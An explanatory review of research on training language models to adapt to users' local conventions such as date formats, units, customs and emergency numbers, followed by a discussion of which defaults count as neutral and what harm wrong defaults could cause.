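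## Can locale-sensitive behaviour be trained reliably?

A prompt or a steering vector changes a model's answers only while someone applies it. Training changes the model itself, so it could give users their own conventions without any effort on their part. To call the result reliable, a developer would have to show four things:

1. The model chooses the right convention from weak cues, such as the format of a phone number.
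2. It does not switch when a cue is irrelevant to the request.
3. It succeeds with countries and conventions that its training left out.
4. It keeps its general skills, such as mathematics.

None of the experiments below tests all four requirements, and none trains a model to choose units or date orders. The second requirement has the least evidence. Col and Chan tried to train two models to ignore an irrelevant location, but the training made almost no difference.

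### More local text in pretraining

Wang and colleagues recommended more varied pretraining text in 2023 because Ernie, which was trained on a large share of Chinese text, listed far more Chinese items than GPT-4 when asked in Chinese. But Ernie scored lower than GPT-4 in English (6.0 against 7.5 out of ten), and the two models differed in much more than their training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. ChatGPT also had less need for extra text than its scores suggested. Its average score in languages other than English rose from 1.4 to 9.9 when the prompt began with "In the culture of" and the name of the language, so its training text must already have covered plenty of local holidays, songs and films.

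In *MAPLE*, a more controlled experiment, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, varying only whether each article began with its web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" with a label for one country, and again with a label for another. A model passed if its preference between the two countries' answers changed to suit the label both times.

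Models with 1 billion parameters passed 6.0% of the pairs when trained without labels and 7.8% when trained with them. For models with 3 billion parameters, the rates were 21.4% and 24.1%. The labels helped a little, but tripling the size of the model helped much more, and even the best model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so chance could account for part of the two- or three-point gain from labels. The prompts also stated the country, so the results don't show how the models would respond to weaker cues.

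The labels could not replace missing text. Models trained without text from a continent were worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels. But the web address alone gave most of the labels' benefit for predicting text. Developers who collect web pages already have the addresses, so keeping them would take little extra work.

Models may also need text written by local people. *MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions from local sources, recommends such text over translations. It also reports that general web searches did not consistently fill the gaps in models' cultural knowledge.

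### Fine-tuning on cultural examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Culture Funnel* that the public datasets for this stage contain too little about culture. They used a model to label 5.6 million texts and found cultural content in 65% of a multilingual web collection, 12% of a set of instruction examples, 18% of a preference dataset and 0.8% of a set of reasoning examples. This comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because the model labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the other datasets, and a longer text is more likely to mention a festival or a place.

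Sahu and colleagues tried two remedies on small models. In one, they gave a finished model, Tiny Aya Global, extra training on only the cultural examples from a large instruction dataset. In the other, they trained the base version of the model on the whole dataset, with labels for the topic, task, country and kind of cultural content. The labels appeared after the prompt and again at the start of the reply. During training, they removed many of the labels at random so that the model would learn to work without them in the prompt.

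| Test | What it covers | Extra cultural training | Labels on all the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Acceptable behaviour in different countries | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Everyday facts about different countries | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Global MMLU-Lite | Academic knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. The first remedy failed the fourth requirement because the model became worse at mathematics and gained almost nothing. The second did much better, perhaps because the model learned to write down the country before answering. That resembles the instruction to infer the user's background first, which worked well in CAPRI. But these labels describe the place a request is about, which may not be where the user lives. The labels also did not improve scores on BLEnD, the closest of these tests to holidays and other everyday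 conventions.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on customs and held back eight countries for testing. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host. The reference answer is to set it aside and open it later. To test whether a false statement would mislead the models, the researchers also added a claim to some prompts that people in the country open gifts immediately.

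One version of each model was trained only on prompts that named the country. A second version was also trained on prompts that made a true or false claim about a custom, and it learned to correct the false claims before answering. The table shows how often the models' advice matched the reference custom in the eight countries held back from training.

| Model | Training | Country only | With the true custom | With a false custom |
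|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.2% | 91.5% | 17.1% |
| | Country prompts | 67.0% | 99.5% | 6.3% |
| | True and false customs added | 68.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 62.5% | 93.8% | 15.7% |
| | Country prompts | 70.5% | 99.8% | 4.1% |
| | True and false customs added | 70.4% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | None | 73.7% | 95.3% | 47.3% |
| | Country prompts | 77.3% | 100.0% | 18.3% |
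| | True and false customs added | 74.4% | 88.8% | 93.4% |

With country prompts alone, training raised scores by 4 to 8 points in countries left out of training and by 5 to 12 points in those included. This is the best evidence here for the third requirement. It also suggests that much of the improvement came from learning how to use a country's name or how to phrase the advice, since the models saw no examples from the countries left out. The same model wrote all the scenarios from the same Australian guide to national customs, so the test does not show that the training would help with a different kind of question.

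Training on country prompts also made the models more likely to accept false customs. Adding false customs to the training fixed this, but the models then followed true customs less often than before any of this training. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. An assistant should believe a user in Jakarta who says that her family opens presents straight away.

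The untrained models usually had the right knowledge when a false custom misled them. In cases where Llama could answer correctly from the country alone, it resisted the false custom only 26% of the time. Blocking the model from using the false sentence while it answered raised the figure to 89%. Attributing the same sentence to a guide to local customs made all three untrained models resist it even less often, in at most 7.5% of cases. A chatbot that looks up local conventions online could therefore replace a correct answer with an error from a web page.

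The untrained models' answers matched the custom of the named country more often when they chose between two options (76% to 87%) than when they wrote the advice themselves (58% to 75%). Multiple-choice results, including those from *MAPLE*, may therefore overstate how well a model would adapt in conversation.

Choosing good training examples is also difficult. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets and found no single measure of a dataset's language that predicted good results across all of them.

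### Ratings from people who know the culture

Developers can also show a model pairs of replies and train it to favour the better one. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to rate replies to questions about culture from 1 to 10. For each of about 2,900 training questions, the researchers took the replies with the highest and lowest ratings. Their main method, direct preference optimization, increases this margin:

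Margin = β × [log(new P(better) ÷ old P(better)) − log(new P(worse) ÷ old P(worse))]

P is the probability that the model gives a reply, before (old) or after (new) training, and β is a constant that the researcher sets. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the margin is β × (log 2 + log 2), or about 1.4β. The method can only make a reply more or less likely, so it works best when the model has already learned something about the subject.

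Guo and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 150 new questions per culture, with GPT-4o as the judge. Every average score rose, some only slightly. In Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.8 to 4.9 out of ten, and Mistral 7B from 3.5 to 3.6. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start stronger benefit more. Mistral's results fit this, but Llama began well behind Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 in all three languages and still gained more than either.

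Training on CARE, which contains ratings from native speakers, did not always work better than training on translated general-purpose preferences. In Chinese, Gemma 2 9B scored 6.9 with CARE and 6.4 with the general-purpose preferences. In Arabic, it scored 5.8 with either, and Llama scored 3.9 with either. Some of the improvement in Arabic may therefore come from practice at answering well in Arabic, whatever the subject.

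Training on the raters' judgements still worked better than training on example answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on CARE's written answers cut its Chinese score from 7.3 to 5.4, while preference training raised it to 7.6. According to Guo and colleagues, preference training did not harm the models' general abilities. It also improved most results on two outside tests of cultural knowledge, but not on the Arabic questions in one of them.

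For Japanese, the researchers could compare preference training with the much larger intervention used to make the Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that received further pretraining and instruction tuning on Japanese text.

| Model | Original | Preference training | Japanese text (Swallow) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
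| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Training on Japanese text added between 1.1 and 3.1 points, far more than preference training did. After both kinds of training, the small Llama model scored slightly higher than the original Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 5.8. A country with enough text and money could train a model this way, but a separate model for each locale would be expensive, and many languages have much less text than Japanese.

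### Sharing facts while keeping local answers

A model should give the same answer in Korean and English when asked what percentage of the body is water. Developers therefore use cross-lingual alignment, which makes a model's internal representations of different languages more alike so that facts learned in one are available in the others. But the correct emergency number depends on where the user is, and the same training could make a model's answers to that question converge too.

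Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured both effects on the base version of Gemma 3 12B, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

Transfer = accuracy on universal questions after alignment − accuracy before

Localization = accuracy on local questions after alignment − accuracy before

The universal questions came from Global MMLU. The local ones came from BLEnD, with phrases such as "in Greece" removed so that only the language indicated the country. The researchers tried four methods:

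- One fine-tuned the model on English requests and replies that Google Translate had put into the other languages.
- Another also rewarded the model for representing a sentence and its translation similarly in a middle layer.
- A third used a version of preference training in which the better reply was in the language of the question and the worse one was in another language.
- The last added a steering vector that pushed the model's internal state towards English.

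All four methods improved average transfer, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but reduced localization. The preference method gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. In Spanish, only answers for Spain counted as correct, so a switch from Spain's answer to Mexico's would also have lowered the score.

This experiment also bears on Mor-Lan and colleagues' finding that American answers become more common after instruction tuning. Longer lists of answers could have produced that result, but Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so each reply counted only once. About 40% of the local questions included an American or British answer, and the three methods that trained the model all made it choose that answer more often when the question was in another language. The preference itself can therefore grow during training. The cause may be the training data, though, because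 the replies were translated from English. Repeating the experiment with replies written by Korean or Greek speakers would help to separate the effect of translated content from that of alignment.

Han and colleagues propose steering the model at two layers as it answers. They add the vector towards English at layer 20 of 48, where it helps most with universal questions, and a vector towards local answers at layer 28, where it interferes less with the first. This "surgical steering" improved both scores compared with steering towards English alone. It also made the models choose American and British answers less often, by up to 4 points, but the aligned models still chose them more often than the original model did.

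The researchers conclude that alignment permanently destroys some cultural knowledge. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a steering vector may fail to recover knowledge the model still has. Putting the country names back into the questions would be a more direct test. If the aligned model then answered as well as the original, it would have lost only its tendency to use language as a cue.

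### What OpenAI says about localization

A developer also has to decide what a localized model should do. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* explained how the Model Spec applies to versions of ChatGPT for particular countries. It says AI should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect local norms and values. A localized version may sound different, but it has to keep the same "substance or balance of facts". OpenAI was then testing a version for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum.

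The rule seems aimed at governments that might want a chatbot to give their own version of history. How it applies to ordinary conventions is less clear. Changing 104 °F to 40 °C doesn't alter the substance, but changing the end of the tax year from 31 December to 31 March gives the user a different fact. That is surely acceptable if the reply names the country, since both statements are true. The February statement does not mention units, dates or calendars, or specify which conventions a model should use when the user's location is unknown.

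National versions would settle only some of these questions. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version that suits the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates. But most residents are foreign nationals. An Indian accountant in Dubai needs answers based on local labour law, but she may not want the local dialect or an assistant that assumes she celebrates Eid.

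### Leaving the format to ordinary software

For dates and units, a developer may not need to train the model at all. The model could write a neutral value with a label, and ordinary locale software could turn it into the user's format. Suppose a user asks when a clinic reopens:

1. The model writes "The clinic reopens on" followed by a date field that contains 2026-04-03.
2. The program looks up the user's settings for language, region and calendar.
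3. It displays "3 April 2026" in Britain, "April 3, 2026" in the United States, or 14 Farvardin 1405 for someone who uses the Persian calendar.

With this approach, the model doesn't have to guess from weak cues if the settings are right. The approach works for every country in the software's tables and doesn't affect the model's other skills. The model also doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, which matters most for calendars. In SPAN, GPT-4o did far better when it could run conversion code.

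| Convention | Neutral value from the model | Can software do the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and clock times | Date, time and time zone | Yes |
| Temperature, distance and weight | Number, unit and precision | Yes |
| Order of given name and surname | The two parts of the name | Yes |
| Prices | Amount, currency and date | Partly: conversion needs an exchange rate |
| Emergency numbers and tax years | The type of fact and the country | Partly: someone must maintain a table |
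| American or British English | A text in one variety | Partly: spelling is easier than vocabulary |
| Characters' names, meals and manners | None | No |

The model still has to supply the right details. If it writes "about 5 miles" without marking the number as approximate, the software may print "8.04672 km". It must also leave some values unconverted, such as those in quotations or in directions for driving abroad. The software helps only with output. When a user types 03/04/2026, the model or the program still has to interpret it as a date in March or April, though it can use the same stored setting.

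Conversion isn't enough for prices. A program can convert five dollars to naira at today's rate, but that doesn't give the usual price of a cup of coffee in Lagos, which the model has to know or look up. A story has no neutral value to convert. If a user asks for one about a family breakfast, the model has to choose the characters' names and what they eat, and it can't look up in a table whether this user wants a family like their own.

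## Whose perspective is treated as neutral

An American who asks a chatbot in English when the tax year ends can often leave out the country, while an Australian has to add "in Australia". Critics argue that a default shows whose situation a system treats as normal, because everyone else has to say how they differ. A counterargument is that a default is only a guess about the most likely user or the most likely next words, and does not imply a judgment of anyone's worth.

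### Marked and unmarked

The critics' argument has roots in linguistics. In the 1930s, Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson proposed that many pairs in language are unequal because one member carries a "mark" that the other lacks. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) illustrates this with "dog" and "bitch". "Bitch" specifies a female, while "dog" can mean either a male or any dog, so the unmarked word names both one kind and the whole category. "The constitution" worked the same way when a model answered a French question with the date of the American constitution. According to Bybee, Jakobson thought such asymmetries were found throughout culture as well as language.

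Jakobson also saw the idea in politics. In a 1930 letter, quoted at the head of Wurzel's *On Markedness*, he recalled that the Soviet secret police presumed everyone to be a White Guard, an enemy from the civil war, until someone proved otherwise. Soviet allegiance was therefore the marked case. The police did not favour White Guards, so the example shows that being unmarked is different from being favoured, though it still determines who has to prove something.

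The feminist theorist Donna Haraway applied the idea to science. In *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), she criticises observers who claim to see everything from nowhere, which she calls the "god trick". She argues that everyone sees from somewhere, and that objectivity means being open about where, so that others can hold the observer to account. She still wants faithful accounts of a real world, and she warns against romanticising the views of less powerful people. By her standard, answering "911" without naming a country is a fault because the reader can't tell which place the answer comes from.

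Bowker and Star (1999) argue in *Sorting Things Out* that every standard and classification favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and "not bad, but dangerous". People seldom notice a standard until it fails them, such as when they travel abroad without the right plug adapter.

Psychology researchers have often described findings from mostly Western subjects as facts about "people". *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68% of research subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which had only 12% of the world's population. The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett suggested that his colleagues would bristle if a leading journal added "of American Undergraduate Psychology Students" to its title. Henrich and colleagues also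 reviewed comparisons between societies and found that psychology's standard subjects were often unusual, even in how strongly an optical illusion affected them.

Henrich and colleagues consider it reasonable to generalise from a narrow group if people vary little on the matter or if the group is near the middle of the range. These conditions are also useful for judging defaults. Celsius meets the second condition because most of the world uses it, while Fahrenheit meets neither.

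### The case for a statistical guess

Haspelmath wants linguists to give up the term "markedness". He counts twelve meanings of it and argues that simpler causes, above all how often people use a form, explain most of what it describes. For instance, English adds an ending to most plurals but not to the singular. If people talk about single things more often, that could explain the difference without assuming that the singular is more normal.

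The same explanation works for language models. A model learns to predict text that mentions dollars more than other currencies, so it answers in dollars. This can happen without anyone at the company believing that Americans matter more. Always giving the most common answer can also produce the largest number of correct replies, as with the invented weights for emergency numbers.

This is a good answer to anyone who alleges a deliberate preference, but a weaker one to Haraway or to Bowker and Star, whose arguments do not depend on intent. "Likeliest" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the most likely user or the most likely text. These can differ a great deal. Nayeem and Rafiei found that a country's share of image captions and similar text followed its GDP more closely than its population. A model that guesses from text will therefore tend to favour rich countries, whoever is asking.

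Someone also has to decide how to judge a system's guesses. A developer who maximises the number of correct answers treats a wrong emergency number and a wrong spelling as equally bad, and may leave the same users with the wrong answer every time. The default can arise from frequency alone, but accepting those errors means judging how much errors matter for different users.

### Where each account fits the evidence

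Mor-Lan and colleagues found American answers in half of all replies to non-English questions, about twice the rate expected from coincidence. This suggests that the defaults are not good guesses about the user, because few Americans would ask a question in these languages. Spanish is a partial exception, since tens of millions of people in the United States speak it. Many of the replies with American answers also gave a correct local one, but a guess about the user doesn't explain why the American answer was added.

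A model's prediction of which text is likely to come next explains these results better. People write about the United States in many languages, so an American fact can be a likely continuation even when the reader is not American. This explanation supports much of the critics' case, because it means the default depends on whom people write about.

Other evidence does not fit a single American viewpoint. Miao and colleagues found that some models guessed the user was American but still preferred metric units. The evidence on values is also mixed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on a set of cultural dimensions. When the prompt specified no culture, five models were closest to the United States, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were furthest from China, by an average of more than 40 points per dimension.

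But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, scored closest to Iran, though neither is likely to reflect an Iranian outlook. A model that gives moderate answers to everything will be close to whichever country has moderate scores, so the country nearest a model need not be the source of its answers. The same caution applies to the five models nearest the United States.

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) looked for an American default in creative writing. They asked one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to complete English sentences such as "Time is like ..." about time, death, success, family and freedom. For each subject, the model wrote 20 metaphors with no country specified and 20 for each of five countries, or 600 in total.

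The researchers converted every metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged each set of 20. They then checked whether the average for the set with no country was closer to the American average than to each of the others. The table shows the number of statistically significant results across the five subjects.

| US compared with | Closer to the US | Closer to the other country | No significant difference |
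|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0 | 1 (success) | 4 |
| China | 1 (death) | 0 | 4 |
| India | 3 (time, death, freedom) | 0 | 2 |
| Brazil | 2 (time, death) | 1 (freedom) | 2 |

Chang and colleagues describe this as "Western defaultism", though they acknowledge that it varies by subject. The label is too strong for these results. Twelve of the 20 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the metaphors with no country were never significantly closer to the United States than to Japan.

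Some of the gaps may also reflect the model's picture of India and China more than its default. In 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, a clay pot breaks and the air inside it rejoins the sky. In most of the Chinese ones, a leaf falls back to its roots. A set built around one distinctive image will be far from almost any varied set, American or not. This does not explain the result for Brazil, whose metaphors for death were slightly more varied than the American ones.

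Every prompt that named a country also specified a "culturally grounded" metaphor, and this wording probably encouraged national images. When the prompt named no country, the metaphors were often poetic but had no obvious national symbols. They are more like Jakobson's unmarked word, which leaves something unspecified, than a hidden American answer. The study covers only one model writing in English, so other models or languages could give a different result.

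Counting how often a model mentions each country may not reveal which one it treats as normal. Models may have chosen Japan so often for questions about culture because they treat it as special, or "marked".

A better test would ask a model questions that name no country and measure how often it writes "In Japan" before a Japanese rule and "In the United States" before an American one. If it labelled the Japanese rules much more often, that would be direct evidence that it treats American rules as the default.

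### Five candidates for a neutral default

The answer to the English question "What date is Good Friday in 2026? Answer in figures." depends on the church and the local date format. Catholic and Protestant churches observe it on 3 April, and most Orthodox churches on 10 April. Among the ten countries in CAPRI, Brazil, Britain, France, India and Israel usually write the day first. China, Iran, Japan and South Korea write the year first, and the United States writes the month first.

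| Basis for the default | Reply | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to countries | 03/04/2026 | Americans read it as March 4, and Israel counts as much as India |
| Weight by population | 03/04/2026 | Americans still misread it, and small countries have almost no influence |
| Likeliest user, if most are American | 04/03/2026 | Britons and Indians read it as 4 March |
| International standard (ISO 8601) | 2026-04-03 | It is clear, but unfamiliar to many people outside technical work |
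| No default | "Which format, and which church?" | The user has to answer two questions to get one date |

The first four replies also assume the Western churches' date for Good Friday. A rule for choosing the format does not determine which Good Friday the user means.

Weighting cultures equally still requires someone to decide how to divide up the world and which cultures to include. Haraway anticipated this problem when she described relativism as "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, for example, count West Java separately from the rest of Indonesia, and splitting other countries in the same way would change what counts as unbiased.

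Weighting by population has a similar weakness. Day-first countries lead by roughly 1.8 billion people to 1.7 billion, but without India, year-first countries would lead by a wide margin. This method also counts hundreds of millions of people who never use the chatbot or never write to it in English.

A company could avoid that by basing its defaults on its actual users, but then its past success in one country would determine how well it serves the others. People who get poor answers may leave, which makes the remaining users even less representative. The same rule could also give everyone Fahrenheit because Americans were the largest single group.

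International standards are the clearest option. Hardly anyone will misread 2026-04-03, and most of the world measures temperature in Celsius. But these standards were not neutral in origin. Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582, largely to stop Easter from drifting through the seasons. Catholic states adopted it first, and Britain followed in 1752 and Russia in 1918. Most Orthodox churches still calculate Easter by the older Julian calendar, so their Good Friday usually falls on a different date from that of Western churches.

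The metric system comes from revolutionary France, which based the metre on a meridian through Paris. Seventeen states signed the 1875 treaty that put the system under international control, and all of them except the Ottoman Empire were in Europe or the Americas. Bowker and Star point out that the best standard does not always win. A standard may spread because many people already use it or because influential users prefer it, and once it has spread, it is expensive to change.

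Their main example is the international list of diseases and causes of death, which officials have revised about every ten years since the 1890s. People in some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death, while people in others dismiss it as superstition. Whoever compiles a shared list has to take a position on such cases, even though the list is meant to let countries compare their records.

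A standard's history alone is a poor reason to reject it, though. The metre originated in revolutionary France, but billions of people use it without any attachment to that history. The metric system is a better default than the American one under Henrich and colleagues' second condition. It is still inconvenient for Americans, just as the Gregorian calendar is for an Iranian who knows the same Friday as 14 Farvardin 1405.

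An AI system can hardly avoid defaults. For Good Friday, even the answer "3 April 2026", which avoids the problem of date order, uses an English month name, the Gregorian calendar and the Western churches' date. The most defensible reply is probably "3 April 2026, or 10 April in most Orthodox churches". This still favours one reading, but the reader can see which one, as Haraway recommends. Tax years and emergency numbers have no international standard, so naming the country matters even more.

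### What users report

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) describes a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. English was not the main language for 83% of them, and 89.5% of that group (about 60 of 67 people) said they switched out of their main language when using AI. Most switched to English, mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers.

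Someone who switches to English for a better answer may give up the main clue to where they live, and then have to state their country. An Egyptian in the survey asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and received figures that had little to do with Egypt. Wang and Suresh found that models often described American rules when asked in English and almost never when asked in Chinese.

Other complaints concerned local knowledge and manners. A speaker of Kajkavian, a group of Croatian dialects, could not find out from AI whether the number 11 tram was running, although it could answer questions about a Toronto line even when they used the line's nicknames. A German participant said that AI got levels of formality wrong. Overall, 63% of participants reported that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10.

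These percentages describe the people who answered, not AI users in general. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research contacts, and people annoyed by a cultural mistake may have been more willing to take part. Half the participants worked in technology or engineering, where coding was the most common use, so some may have switched to English out of professional habit. Most participants were fully fluent in English, so the survey largely missed people who cannot switch to it. The results could therefore overstate how common the problems are and understate how serious they can be.

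The survey also did not ask which AI systems people meant, so it cannot show whether newer models cause fewer complaints. In one of the headline results, Cohere reports that 67% of participants expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture further or reduce it to stereotypes. This result is weaker than it sounds because it includes everyone who chose 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in demand for culturally aware AI.

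### Friction and harm

A wrong default is mostly an inconvenience if the user can see it and fix it before acting. It becomes dangerous when the answer looks complete, or when the user has no reason or no time to check it.

| Wrong default | Would the user notice? | What could follow | What the record shows so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| American spelling | Usually | Some editing | Frequent in tests |
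| Oven temperature in °F | Yes, if the reply gives the unit | A conversion | Wrong units in CAPRI |
| Day and month reversed | Often not | A missed appointment | Misread dates in a business product, according to SAP |
| Another country's tax or benefit rules | Often not | A penalty or a lost claim | Wrong-country answers in tests, and complaints about legal tasks in Cohere's survey |
| Blood sugar limit without a unit | Not always | The wrong treatment | Complaints about health questions in general, but no case involving units |
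| Emergency number | Perhaps only when the call fails | Delayed help | A reply of "911" in LocQA that would be wrong in Spain |

An answer can look ordinary and still cause someone to miss a deadline. In Britain, people who file their tax returns online normally have to do so by 31 January. Someone there who relied on the usual American deadline of 15 April could file more than ten weeks late.

The medical example also shows that following an international standard is not always safe. British blood sugar meters use millimoles per litre, which fits the international system of units, while American meters use milligrams per decilitre. The same blood sugar level gives a number about 18 times larger on an American meter. Suppose a chatbot tells an American with diabetes, without giving a unit, that her blood sugar is too low if it falls below 4. Her meter shows 50, so she thinks she is safe.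 In British units her reading is about 2.8, and she needs sugar quickly.

Confusion over units has caused serious accidents without any AI. In 1983, an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel mid-flight after staff used a conversion factor for pounds when they needed kilograms. The pilots glided it to a landing and nobody died.

There is much less evidence about AI defaults. LocQA, WildSEEK and the study by Wang and Suresh examined the models' answers but not what users did with them, so a wrong emergency number in a test does not show that anyone was injured. Cohere lists legal, government and medical questions among the tasks people would use AI for more if it understood their culture, but it describes no injury, missed deadline or financial loss. The clearest measured effect on people comes from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing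 more like that of Americans.

The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that none have happened. Someone who misses a deadline may blame themselves, and a person writing an incident report may not mention that the chatbot's answer was correct for another country. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know where the user was, what the chatbot said and what the user did next.
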